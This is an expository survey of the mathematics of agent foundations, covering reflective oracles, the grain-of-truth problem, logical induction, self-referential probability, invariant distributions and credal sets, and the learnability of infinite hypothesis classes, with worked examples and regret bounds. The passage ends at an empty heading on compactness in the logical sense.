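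Switching to a weaker topology makes the ball compact but f discontinuous. In this topology, a sequence in the ball converges whenever each coordinate does. The points (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), … then converge to 0, and so do their images, but f(0) is (1, 0, 0, …).

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that each predict the other by running it will never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this loop with an oracle, an idealised device that programs can query. A program can query whether a given program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with probability above a given fraction p. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability equals p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

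Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability ½. This equals the threshold, so the rules permit the oracle to answer randomly.

To prove that one oracle can handle all programs at once, Fallenstein and colleagues list a number between 0 and 1 for every query (the probability that the oracle answers yes) and for every program (the probability that it outputs 1). The set of all such lists is a product of unit intervals, which is compact and convex. A set-valued map takes each list to the lists that are consistent with it after one step. If a program's number is above p, the new answer to the query about that program and p must be yes. If it is below p, the answer must be no, and if it equals p, the oracle may answer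 yes with any probability. If a program starts by tossing a coin and continues as N with probability 0.3 or N′ with probability 0.7, its new number is 0.3 times N's number plus 0.7 times N′'s.

The map has a closed graph because strict inequalities still hold after small enough changes. If a program's number is above p in a limiting list, it is eventually above p in the lists converging to that limit, so the answers for those lists are eventually yes, and the limiting answer is yes. The Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem then gives a fixed point, which is a reflective oracle.

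This argument still holds when programs can use unlimited memory and run forever. Each program has a finite text, so there are countably many programs and countably many queries about fractions. If a program may never halt, its number can lie anywhere between its probability of outputting 1 and its probability of not outputting 0.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, even in a world that contains other agents like it. It asks the oracle whether a program E outputs 1 with probability above ½. E is built to output 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of actions 1 and 0. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes action 0.

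When several such agents play a game, the oracle's random answers determine their mixed strategies. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers the agents' queries correctly. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, both players choose heads with probability ½. For finite games with rational payoffs, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. So if two drivers can both keep left or both keep right, some oracles lead them to keep left and others to keep right. The fixed-point theorem does not determine which oracle they use, so the agents have to share one.

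An agent with infinitely many actions can't finish comparing them one at a time, and a better search procedure won't always help, because the game may have no equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each name a natural number and the larger number wins. This game has no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, because either player could almost certainly beat any fixed distribution by naming a large enough number.

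### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. Such a prior contains a "grain of truth". It is hard to construct because the other players are Bayesians too, so the class of policies the prior covers must include the best policies for agents with priors over that same class.

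*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each time t, the class contains the policy that cooperates until time t or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that defects only after the opponent has. Whatever prior an agent has over this class, some policy in the class is a best reply. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

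Their solution is the class of everything that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains a Bayesian mixture over its own members and a best policy for that mixture. To choose between two actions, the agent queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability above ½ exactly when the first action is better, as with E.

Kakutani's theorem and its generalisations show that an oracle exists but not how to compute one. Leike and colleagues find one by searching a tree. Each node at level k gives the first k queries answer probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, so level k has (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ possible nodes, or 729 when k = 3. The search rejects a node if running the relevant programs for k steps reveals an inconsistency, and it backtracks when a node has no acceptable extension. Since each node has finitely many extensions, the search backtracks to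 each level only finitely often and eventually settles on an infinite path, whose limit is a reflective oracle. The same compactness argument produces convergent subsequences of histories over a finite alphabet. The search also needs the fixed-point theorem to guarantee that an infinite path exists.

The resulting oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities, but without any indication of when a guess is close enough.

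Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply one, proving that Bayesian players with beliefs over this class converge to an approximate equilibrium in a known repeated game. They also extend the oracle from binary outputs to any finite alphabet. For each program and input, the new oracle assigns every symbol a probability at least as high as the program's probability of outputting it, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the program sometimes fails to halt, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the symbols.

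The possible assignments form a compact simplex when the alphabet is finite but not when it is countably infinite, and in the infinite case no oracle can meet the definition. Suppose a program can output any natural number. It uses the oracle to estimate the probabilities assigned to its own outputs, draws a number from that distribution, and outputs the next number. The draw finishes with probability 1 because the assigned probabilities add up to 1. If qₙ is the probability assigned to n, consistency requires q₀ = 0 and qₙ₊₁ = qₙ for every n. All the probabilities are then 0, so they can't add up to 1.

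Two changes restore the fixed point, but with either one the program never outputs a number. The first is to use Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle, which treats "does the program output n?" as a separate query for each n and doesn't require the probabilities to sum to 1. The oracle can assign every number probability 0, which is consistent because the program then searches forever for a number to draw and never halts. The second is to have the program write its number as a row of strokes followed by a stop sign, which needs only two symbols. The program never stops because its probability of stopping before the first stroke is 0, and its probability of stopping after k strokes is the same as after k − 1.

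A grain of truth doesn't guarantee learning when the agents don't know which game they are playing. In Leike and colleagues' matching pennies example, one agent repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first wins when the coins match, so it wins ⅔ of the time and the second wins ⅓. Each could win every time by predicting the other. But each can have a prior under which departing from its current policy probably leads to zero reward forever, so neither experiments. This failure occurs with only two actions and two percepts, so compactness can't prevent it.

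The agents do converge if they use Thompson sampling, which means drawing an environment at random from the posterior and temporarily following a best policy for it. Leike and colleagues prove that in any computable game with finitely many actions and percepts, for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1.

### Market prices in logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences it cannot yet prove or refute. Each probability serves as the market price of a share that is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 otherwise. The program is designed so that no efficient trading strategy can exploit these prices for unlimited profit at bounded risk.

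Each day, the program combines many strategies into a single trader that trades shares in finitely many sentences. The possible prices for those sentences form a finite-dimensional cube. A map on the cube adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, the map is continuous and Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. At the fixed point, the trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it can't profit no matter which sentences are true.

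For example, if a trader buys 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the fixed point is 0.7, where it buys nothing. If it always buys one share, the fixed point is 1. But if it buys one share when the price is below ½ and sells one otherwise, there is no fixed point. At every price, the trader then gains at least ½ if the sentence is true when it bought or false when it sold. The definition of a trader therefore requires its orders to vary continuously with prices.

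The program needs only an approximate fixed point. On day n, it tries lists of rational-number prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the trader's total gain over all days is at most 1. The program can check each list in finite time because each day's market contains finitely many sentences.

The number of sentences can grow without limit from day to day, but the set of possible prices would be compact even in a market for all sentences at once. That market would still have a fixed point if each order depended continuously on the prices, though the program could no longer check every order in finite time.

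Infinity causes a different difficulty when we take the limit of the prices over time. Suppose the program reasons from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and that these axioms are consistent. For every n, its probability that no proof of a contradiction has n or fewer symbols converges to 1. But *Logical Induction* shows that its limiting probability that no proof of a contradiction exists at all is strictly below 1. The remaining probability goes to a proof of "nonstandard" length, meaning a length that is none of the ordinary numbers 1, 2, 3, …. The program never excludes such lengths because the axioms cannot rule them out. Some of the probability over the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction has therefore escaped to infinity.

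### A probability that describes itself

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent, sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes a "loophole" that Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found by replacing truth with probability.

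The language contains a symbol P for the probabilities of its own sentences. Under the reflection principle, if the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

The compact space here is the set of coherent probability assignments. Like finitely additive distributions, they form a closed, convex subset of a product of intervals, because each coherence condition, such as P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), involves finitely many sentences. A set-valued map takes each assignment to the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" that is true of the original assignment. At least one such assignment always exists, because we can interpret the symbol P as the original assignment. The graph is closed for the same reason as with reflective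 oracles, so the map has a fixed point even when the language is infinite.

The strict inequalities are essential. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, the principle would force it to be 1, and if P(G) were above 0.3, the principle would force it to be 0. So P(G) must be exactly 0.3. If the principle also required the assignment to give probability 1 to "P(G) is exactly 0.3", G would have probability 0, a contradiction. With strict inequalities, the assignment gives probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.299 and 0.301, and to P(G) being in any narrower interval around 0.3. It also gives probability 0.3 to P(G) being slightly below 0.3.

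Countable additivity fails here. With probability 0.3, P(G) is below 0.3, and so is at most 0.3 − 1/n for some natural number n. But for each particular n, the reflection principle implies that P(G) is that low with probability 0. The probability that such an n exists among the first N numbers is therefore 0 for every N. If the assignment were countably additive over the ordinary natural numbers, the probability that any such n exists would be the limit of these probabilities as N grows, which is 0 rather than 0.3.

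Every assignment that satisfies the reflection principle has this difficulty if its language can express G and reason about real numbers, so choosing a different fixed point would not remove it. Requiring countable additivity would block the existence proof, because the countably additive assignments do not form a closed set. An agent whose beliefs satisfy the reflection principle can describe them to any precision, but it must give positive probability to the existence of numbers larger than any it could name.

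### Long-run behaviour as a fixed point

Many agents run indefinitely, and their long-run behaviour can also be a fixed point. Suppose the agent and its environment form a Markov process, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. One step of the process maps each distribution over states to the distribution one step later, and the fixed points of this map are the invariant distributions. The space of distributions is convex, and it is compact if the state space is compact. If the transition rule is also weakly continuous, the map is continuous and a fixed point exists.

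The Krylov–Bogoliubov theorem replaces compactness of the state space with tightness. Let μₙ be the average of the distributions at times 0 to n − 1. Advancing μₙ by one step drops the first distribution and adds a new one, each with weight 1/n, so the expectation of any payoff between −1 and 1 changes by at most 2/n. If the averages are tight, some subsequence converges weakly to a distribution μ. Along this subsequence, the advanced averages also converge to μ, since the difference of at most 2/n vanishes. By continuity, they also converge to the distribution one step after μ, so one step leaves μ unchanged.

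The theorem uses averages because the distributions may not converge. If a process alternates between states 0 and 1, its distribution changes at every step, but the averages of those distributions converge to the distribution that gives each state probability ½.

The process that moves from n to n + 1 on the natural numbers has no invariant probability distribution. Such a distribution would have to assign probability zero to the number 0 and give every other number the same probability as the number before it, so all the probabilities would be zero and could not sum to 1. The time averages of the process are uniform distributions on longer and longer ranges. These are not tight, though their finitely additive limits are invariant.

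A random walk shows how close to this failure a process can come. Suppose an agent keeps a list of unfinished tasks. At each step the list grows by one task with probability p, and otherwise the agent finishes one task if there is any. Let π(n) be the invariant probability of n tasks. The flow from n to n + 1 must equal the flow back, so

p × π(n) = (1 − p) × π(n + 1).

Each probability is therefore p/(1 − p) times the previous one. With p = 0.4, this ratio is ⅔, and the probabilities add up to 1 if π(n) = ⅓ × (⅔)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, the ratio is 1, so the probabilities would all be equal. With p above 0.5, they would increase with n, unless they were all zero. In both cases their sum would be either 0 or infinite, so there is no invariant distribution.

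| Probability of a new task | Ratio | Long-run chance of an empty list | Mean length | Length stays below this at least 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 2 | 12 |
| 0.49 | 0.961 | 3.9% | 24.5 | 116 |
| 0.499 | 0.996 | 0.4% | 249.5 | 1,152 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 or more | None exists | None exists | None exists |

With p = 0.4, a Lyapunov condition also proves that an invariant distribution exists: the expected value of 1.22 to the power of the list's length falls by about 2% per step whenever the list isn't empty. At p = 0.5, the list still empties infinitely often with probability 1, but the average time between empty lists is infinite. The probability that the list holds at most k tasks tends to 0 for every fixed k, so recurrence alone doesn't guarantee an invariant distribution.

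The table also shows why an agent that knows only that p is below 0.5 can't bound its workload in advance. Each such p has an invariant distribution, but the family of those distributions is not tight.

Limiting the list to 1,000 tasks makes the state space finite, so an invariant distribution exists for every p. If p = 0.6 and the agent discards new tasks when the list is full, the list is full about a third of the time and has more than 988 tasks about 99% of the time. Raising the limit moves this distribution up by the same amount, so the fixed point reflects the limit more than the agent.

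### Invariant credal sets

For each state, an agent may know only a credal set of possible distributions over the next state. Infra-Bayesian theory has a fixed-point result for this case, in which the fixed point is also a credal set. If this set describes the agent's beliefs about today's state, it also describes its beliefs about tomorrow's.

The result applies to Polish spaces, including the natural numbers, under three conditions:

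- The space has a complete metric in which no two states are more than 1 apart. Any complete metric can be cut off at 1 without changing which sequences converge.
- Each state leads to a credal set with compact almost-support. These sets vary continuously with the state, and the states in any compact set share almost-supports.
- For some c < 1, the credal sets that follow any two states x and x′ are at most c times as far apart as x and x′ themselves.

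The distance between credal sets is the Hausdorff distance. Under these conditions, exactly one credal set with compact almost-support is invariant, and repeated steps from any other credal set with compact almost-support converge to it.

For example, suppose a counter resets to 0 at each step with some probability and otherwise increases by 1. The agent knows only that the reset probability is always between 0.1 and 0.3 and may change from step to step. Suppose also that any two distinct numbers are at distance 1. From any number, the counter has at least a 10% chance of moving to 0, so for each distribution that can follow one number, some distribution that can follow another differs from it by at most 0.9. The third condition therefore holds with c = 0.9. In the invariant credal set, the probability that the counter is at least k lies between 0.7ᵏ and 0.9ᵏ, because the counter is at least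 k exactly when the last k steps contained no reset. For k = 10, the range is about 3% to 35%.

The third condition is so strong that the list of tasks with p = 0.4 violates it under the same distance, even though the list has an invariant distribution. A list of 0 tasks and a list of 10 can't reach the same length in one step, so their next distributions are still at distance 1. The same problem arises over any fixed number of steps, because some pairs of lengths are too far apart to meet in that time. The result therefore gives a sufficient condition for an invariant set to exist, but failing the condition doesn't rule one out.

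### Fixed points without compactness

The result for credal sets relies on a contraction of a complete space, as discounted planning does. This method can handle unbounded choices. Suppose each of two firms sets its price at $10 plus half of the other's price. Prices have no upper limit, but each round of replies halves the distance to the fixed point, where both firms charge $20. If each firm instead charged $10 more than the other, the replies would preserve distances, and prices would rise forever.

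Unlike contraction arguments, compactness arguments often leave several fixed points and no efficient way to reach any of them. But many strategic problems don't involve contractions. In matching pennies, for example, a player's best reply can reverse when the opponent's probability of heads moves from just below ½ to just above it.

Order can also replace compactness. If an ordered set has a least element and every chain in it has a least upper bound, then any monotone map from the set to itself, meaning one that preserves the order, has a least fixed point. The map doesn't have to be continuous. For example, the map on [0, 1] that takes every number below ½ to 0.3 and every other number to 0.8 jumps at ½ but has fixed points at 0.3 and 0.8. The condition on chains is still essential, since the map from n to n + 1 on the natural numbers is monotone and has no fixed point.

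Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) uses monotone fixed points to let a language contain its own truth predicate. The construction starts with no verdicts about which sentences are true. It first settles sentences that don't mention truth, then sentences about the truth of those, and so on through infinitely many stages. Later stages add verdicts but never reverse earlier ones, so the process reaches a fixed point. However, some sentences never receive a verdict, including "this sentence is not true".

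*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Kripke's construction to probabilities. For some sentences, the construction may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1 inclusive. By contrast, the assignment that Christiano and his co-authors found gives every sentence a definite probability but is not countably additive.

Monotonicity fails for an agent that defies predictions, because raising the predicted probability of an action makes the agent less likely to take it. Monotonicity does hold for the list of tasks. If two copies of the process have the same arrivals and the same chances to finish a task, the copy that starts with more tasks always has at least as many as the other. Starting from an empty list, the probability of having at least k tasks therefore never decreases from one step to the next. If we add ∞ as a possible length, these distributions have a least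 upper bound, which is the least fixed point. With p = 0.4, it is the geometric distribution with ratio ⅔, and with p of 0.5 or more, it puts all the probability on ∞.

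## Which infinite classes of environments can be learned?

A best policy for a prior can exist even if no agent could learn to act well in its actual environment. Learning theory measures success by regret against the best policy for the true hypothesis. An agent learns if its average regret per step tends to 0 as its time horizon grows, or as its discount factor approaches 1, so that reward lost to early exploration matters little. When the class of hypotheses is infinite, this definition can mean two different things.

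### Uniform and pointwise learnability

A class is uniformly learnable if average regret vanishes at one rate for all hypotheses, and pointwise learnable if it vanishes for each hypothesis at its own rate. The literature uses "learnable" for both. Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps the highest regret over the class below a constant times Tᵖ after T rounds, for some p < 1. This is stricter than uniform learnability, which also allows slower rates, such as a highest average regret that falls like 1/ln T. In introductions to infra-Bayesian theory, a class is learnable if regret under each hypothesis merely tends to 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.

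For example, suppose an agent faces a set of levers, or arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 on every pull, and the others give nothing. With a million arms and 1,000 pulls, the agent can try at most one arm in a thousand, so for some position of the rewarding arm, its chance of finding it is at most 0.1%. The best worst-case strategy is to search the arms in random order without repeats. The table shows the resulting average regret.

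| Number of arms | Average regret after 1,000 pulls | Average regret after 1,000,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |
| Infinitely many (supremum, any policy) | 1 | 1 |

With infinitely many arms, no uniform bound below 1 exists. Until the agent finds a reward, its policy fixes a distribution for each pull. Every distribution on the natural numbers is tight, so for any T, arms with high enough numbers have almost no chance of being among the first T pulls. But an agent that tries the arms in order finds arm n on pull n, so its total regret is n − 1. For n = 50, its average regret is 4.9% after 1,000 pulls and tends to 0 as the pulls continue. The class is therefore pointwise but not uniformly learnable.

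Making this class compact in the product topology does not help. The hypotheses "arm n pays" converge, arm by arm, to the hypothesis that no arm pays. Adding this limit makes the class compact, but the worst case is as bad as before because all the original hypotheses are still there. Under a stricter distance, the largest difference between two hypotheses at any arm, any two of the original hypotheses are at distance 1, so the class is not totally bounded.

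Finite action sets do not guarantee uniform learnability either. Suppose an agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lock opens once the agent's latest presses match a secret string. The agent then receives a reward of 1 per step. There are about a million strings of length 20, and 1,000 presses contain only 981 runs of that length, so every policy has less than a 0.1% chance of opening the lock in that time for some string. If the string can have any length, the class is again only pointwise learnable, although the spaces of histories and policies are both compact.

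*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reviews the classical regret bounds for arms with random rewards. With K arms and N ≥ K pulls, every policy has regret of at least a constant times √(KN) in some environment, and some algorithms come within a constant factor of this. These bounds are useless when K is infinite, so, as Kosoy notes, the reward must depend on the arm in some regular way. If the arms form a compact set in D-dimensional space and expected reward is a linear function of position, some algorithm has regret that grows like D√N, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms.

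A compact set of arms is not enough without such regularity. Suppose the arms are the numbers in [0, 1], and the payoff is a continuous peak of height 1 at an unknown position. If the peak can be arbitrarily narrow, no uniform bound exists. If the payoff changes no faster than the position does, a learner can find a nearly optimal arm by dividing [0, 1] into short intervals and trying each midpoint. A similar search works for any totally bounded set of choices. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, the class of all such payoff functions with values in [0, 1] is compact in the stricter distance.

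### Why a prior's tail can be ignored

A countable class of hypotheses can be learned pointwise if each of its finite subsets can be learned, and this requires no topology on the class. To show this, we list the hypotheses and, for each n, take a family of policies, one per discount factor, that learns the first n of them. At discount factor γ, we use the policy from the family with the largest n ≤ 1/(1 − γ) for which regret is below 1/n under each of the first n hypotheses. This n grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so any given hypothesis is eventually among the first n, and regret under it, being below 1/n, tends to 0.

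An agent that maximises expected utility does not have to construct such policies deliberately. A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every hypothesis in the class positive probability. A theorem in infra-Bayesian theory shows that optimal policies for a non-dogmatic prior learn any countable class that is learnable in the pointwise sense. In this theorem, the hypotheses are laws (sets of environments), and regret compares worst-case losses. There is a classical counterpart for ordinary environments.

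The proof starts with some family of policies that learns the class. Given ε > 0, finitely many hypotheses have all but ε/2 of the prior probability. The other hypotheses contribute at most ε/2 to the average regret under the prior, because losses lie between 0 and 1. Once γ is close enough to 1, the family's regret is below ε/2 under each of the finitely many hypotheses, so its average regret is below ε. A policy that is optimal for the prior has the lowest possible average regret, so its average also tends to 0. Its regret under any one hypothesis is at most this average divided by the hypothesis's prior probability, so this regret tends to 0 too.

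The step that discards all but finitely many hypotheses uses tightness of the prior, which a prior that is only finitely additive may lack. Suppose an agent faces infinitely many arms, only one of which gives reward, and its prior assigns probability 0 to that arm being in any given finite set. Then for every discount factor below 1, the agent expects no reward from any policy, so it considers pulling arm 1 forever just as good as trying the arms in order.

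The result is not uniform because the last step of the proof divides the average regret by a hypothesis's prior probability. If that probability is 2⁻²⁰, the average regret must fall below about 10⁻⁸ before the proof guarantees a regret below 1% under that hypothesis. In an uncountable class, most hypotheses have prior probability 0, so the division is impossible and an agent's success depends on whether its posterior converges in a suitable sense.

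### Irreversible moves

The theorem assumes that the class is learnable, but even a class of two environments can be unlearnable. Suppose that in one environment, going left on the first move leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, while going right leads to 0 forever. In the other, the directions are reversed. If the agent goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. One of these is at least ½, however patient the agent is. The class is finite, and therefore compact in any metric, but it is neither uniformly nor pointwise learnable.

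The standard way to exclude such traps is to require that the agent can always recover. A finite-state law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever the environment does within the law. Any countable class of communicating finite-state laws is pointwise learnable.

Recovery may still take arbitrarily long. Suppose that after a wrong first move, the agent receives no reward for n steps, then returns to the start and can choose again. An agent that tries left and switches if left was wrong loses about n steps, which is 0.1% of the total when n is 1,000 and the horizon is a million. If the class contains both versions of this environment for every n, it is pointwise learnable but not uniformly learnable, because an agent with horizon T can't distinguish a delay longer than T from a permanent trap.

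As n grows, these environments agree with the two trap environments for longer and longer. Closing the class under limits therefore adds both of them, which makes even pointwise learning impossible.

### Rates from covering numbers

Appel and Kosoy derive uniform bounds by separating prediction from choice. On each round, an estimator produces a model of how observations depend on actions, and the agent then chooses a distribution over actions that minimises the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient for that estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimator keeps two totals within bounds. The first, at most β, is the squared distance from the estimates to the true model's credal sets. The second, at most α, is the amount by which the estimates overstate the expected reward. Regret over T rounds is then at most

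2T × fuzzy(√(β/T)) + α + 2Tδ.

The second total is necessary because a true model may constrain the reward only loosely. Suppose the model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm gives 0.8, and the estimates keep predicting 0.9. The estimates are consistent with the model, but they overstate the reward by 0.1 on every pull.

For a finite class H, the authors' Robust Universal Estimator works like a prediction market. Each model has a simulated bettor, and the estimator sets the market's odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays at 1 whatever the agent observes. If a model is true, its bettor tends to profit whenever the odds lie outside the model's credal set. No bettor can own more than all the wealth, so the odds can't stay far outside the credal set for long. An additional bettor profits when the odds are too optimistic. The resulting bounds are

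β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ) and α ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With δ = 0.01, β is about 19 for a million models and 26 for a billion. The factor 2|H| appears because each model's bettor starts with wealth 1/(2|H|). If a bettor starts with wealth w, the same reasoning gives a bound of ln(1/(wδ)). Each model in a countable class can therefore have its own bound, as long as the starting wealths add up to no more than 1. But if the class is infinite, the wealths must tend to 0, so no single bound holds for all the models.

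Covering numbers give a common bound for many infinite classes. Let N(r) be the fewest models that cover H at radius r, with distance measured at the action where two models differ most. If the set of outcomes is finite, then for every r > 0 there is an estimator with

β ≤ 2 ln(2N(r)/δ) + 8Tr².

The estimator enlarges the credal set of each of the N(r) chosen models to include every distribution within r of it. If the true model lies within r of a chosen one, the enlarged version contains everything the true model allows, so it is also true, though less precise. The estimator can then run the prediction market on the finitely many enlarged models. A slightly wrong ordinary probabilistic model can't be corrected this way, because it specifies a single distribution.

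For example, if N(r) is at most (1/r)³, setting r = 1/√T gives β ≤ 2 ln(2/δ) + 3 ln T + 8. With δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, this is about 60, so the average squared distance is at most 0.00006. The exponent 3 is the dimension of the class, the limit of ln N(r)/ln(1/r) as r shrinks. (The printed definition omits the logarithm in the numerator, but the calculations that follow it need it.)

A class that is compact under this distance has finite covering numbers at every radius, so with finitely many outcomes the estimates' average error tends to 0 at a rate common to the whole class. But if ln N(r) grows like e^(1/r), the bound on the average squared distance falls only like 1/(ln T)², which is slower than any negative power of T. Compactness alone therefore doesn't give the power-law rates that Appel and Kosoy's definition requires.

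Good estimates are also of little use if telling the models apart requires too much exploration. Suppose exactly one of K arms gives a reward of 1, but the current estimate is that none does. The agent's best distribution over arms is uniform, and each alternative model is then at an average squared distance of 1/K from the estimate. If the overall average squared distance can be at most ε², an opponent can give these models a total weight of Kε² or 1, whichever is smaller. Each model causes a regret of 1, so the coefficient equals that total weight. With a million arms, it starts to fall only when ε is below 0.001, and with infinitely many arms, it stays at 1. Appel and Kosoy prove that no algorithm achieves a power-law rate if the coefficient falls more slowly than every positive power of ε.

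### A smaller class that does the same work

Some infinite-dimensional classes have fast uniform rates because most of their detail does not affect the best policy. Appel and Kosoy study robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At each step, a credal set describes what can be known about the reward and the next state. The agent does not know these credal sets in advance and must learn over T episodes. Even with finitely many outcomes, no fixed-length list of numbers can describe every credal set, because a convex set can have arbitrarily many corners.

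They therefore replace each process with a simpler surrogate. For each step and state, the surrogate recommends one action and places a single constraint on it:

expected value of (reward + f(next state)) ≥ c.

A surrogate allows anything to happen after actions other than the one it recommends. To build a surrogate for a process, we can recommend the action its best policy takes, let f be the total reward the process guarantees from each next state, and let c be the total it guarantees from the current state. Every distribution the process allows satisfies the constraint, so the surrogate is true if the original is. Following the recommendations also guarantees at least as much reward in the surrogate as the best policy guarantees in the original. Low regret against the surrogate therefore implies low regret against the original.

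With 10 steps and 5 states, a surrogate consists of 50 recommended actions and 50 × 6 = 300 numbers, however complicated the original credal sets are. The resulting regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best previous bound grew like T^(2/3). The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that some behaviour the process allows keeps the expected remaining reward in an episode at or below 1, whatever the agent does. This keeps guaranteed values between 0 and 1.

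These results do not provide a fast algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a narrower problem, in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in a finite-dimensional Euclidean space. Reward is linear in the arm and the outcome, and each hypothesis restricts the mean outcome by linear equations. The algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

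The learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and mean outcome it has found possible. It chooses an arm optimistically and repeats it until the average outcome conflicts with the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid to account for what it saw. Each enlargement at least doubles a determinant that can't grow beyond a power of T, so there are about log T enlargements. Each enlargement adds about √T to the regret, and the remaining error adds about 1/√T per round.

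This requires a limit on how close a hypothesis can come to touching the outcome ball at a single point. In a disc of radius 1, a line at distance 0.995 from the centre contains a segment about 0.2 long, while a line at distance 1 touches the disc at one point. A tiny error in estimating the line can therefore greatly change which outcomes are possible. Kosoy and Pathak exclude hypotheses beyond a fixed cutoff, and their regret bound grows as the cutoff loosens.

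Compactness doesn't ensure that computation is feasible. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, or if the arms form a general convex polytope, although both sets are compact and finite-dimensional. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. In another example, finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy, but learning is still hard.

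Implementations have so far made stronger finiteness assumptions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent stores only the corners of its set of a-measures, and its update rule creates no new corners.

### When the learner does not have to search

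An infinite class that isn't totally bounded can still be uniformly learnable if someone else chooses what the learner sees. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that receives one instance at a time and predicts a set of possible labels. Each hypothesis specifies which labels are allowed for each instance. A prediction is correct if it contains the label that then appears and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

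In one of Kosoy's examples, the instances are natural numbers and the labels are 0 and 1. Under hypothesis k, the number k always has label 1, while every other number can have either label. This resembles the problem in which only one arm gives a reward, except that the learner only has to predict k's label correctly when k appears and does not have to find k.

Suppose there will be 10,000 rounds. The learner can predict "0 or 1" the first 100 times a number appears and "1" after that, but once it has seen a number with label 0, it always predicts "0 or 1" for that number. It makes at most 100 mistakes by being too cautious about k. It can be too confident about each other number only once, and only after that number has appeared at least 100 times, so it makes at most 100 such mistakes in 10,000 rounds. The total is at most 200, whatever k is. Kosoy proves that no deterministic learner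 can guarantee fewer than 100.

Every class in this setting falls into one of three groups, in which the optimal number of mistakes over N rounds is bounded by a constant, is of order √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. A finite class H is always in the first group, with at most |H| − 1 mistakes. The class of all functions that assign one label to each natural number is in the third, because earlier labels give no information about the labels of new numbers. Kosoy assumes that the set of labels is finite but places no restriction on the set of instances.

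To prove the √N bound for infinite classes, Kosoy constructs a finite class for each horizon N. Each member runs a standard learning algorithm on that algorithm's own predictions, except in a limited number of rounds where it inserts other labels. The number of these rounds is at most the infinite class's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an optimal learner would make if it saw the full set of allowed labels after each round. For every hypothesis and every sequence of N instances, some member gives the same answers as the hypothesis. In the example, the dimension is 1, so a horizon of 10,000 requires at most 1 + 10,000 × 2 = 20,001 members. The number of members grows with N, but the regret depends only on the logarithm of that number.

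### Compactness in the logical sense

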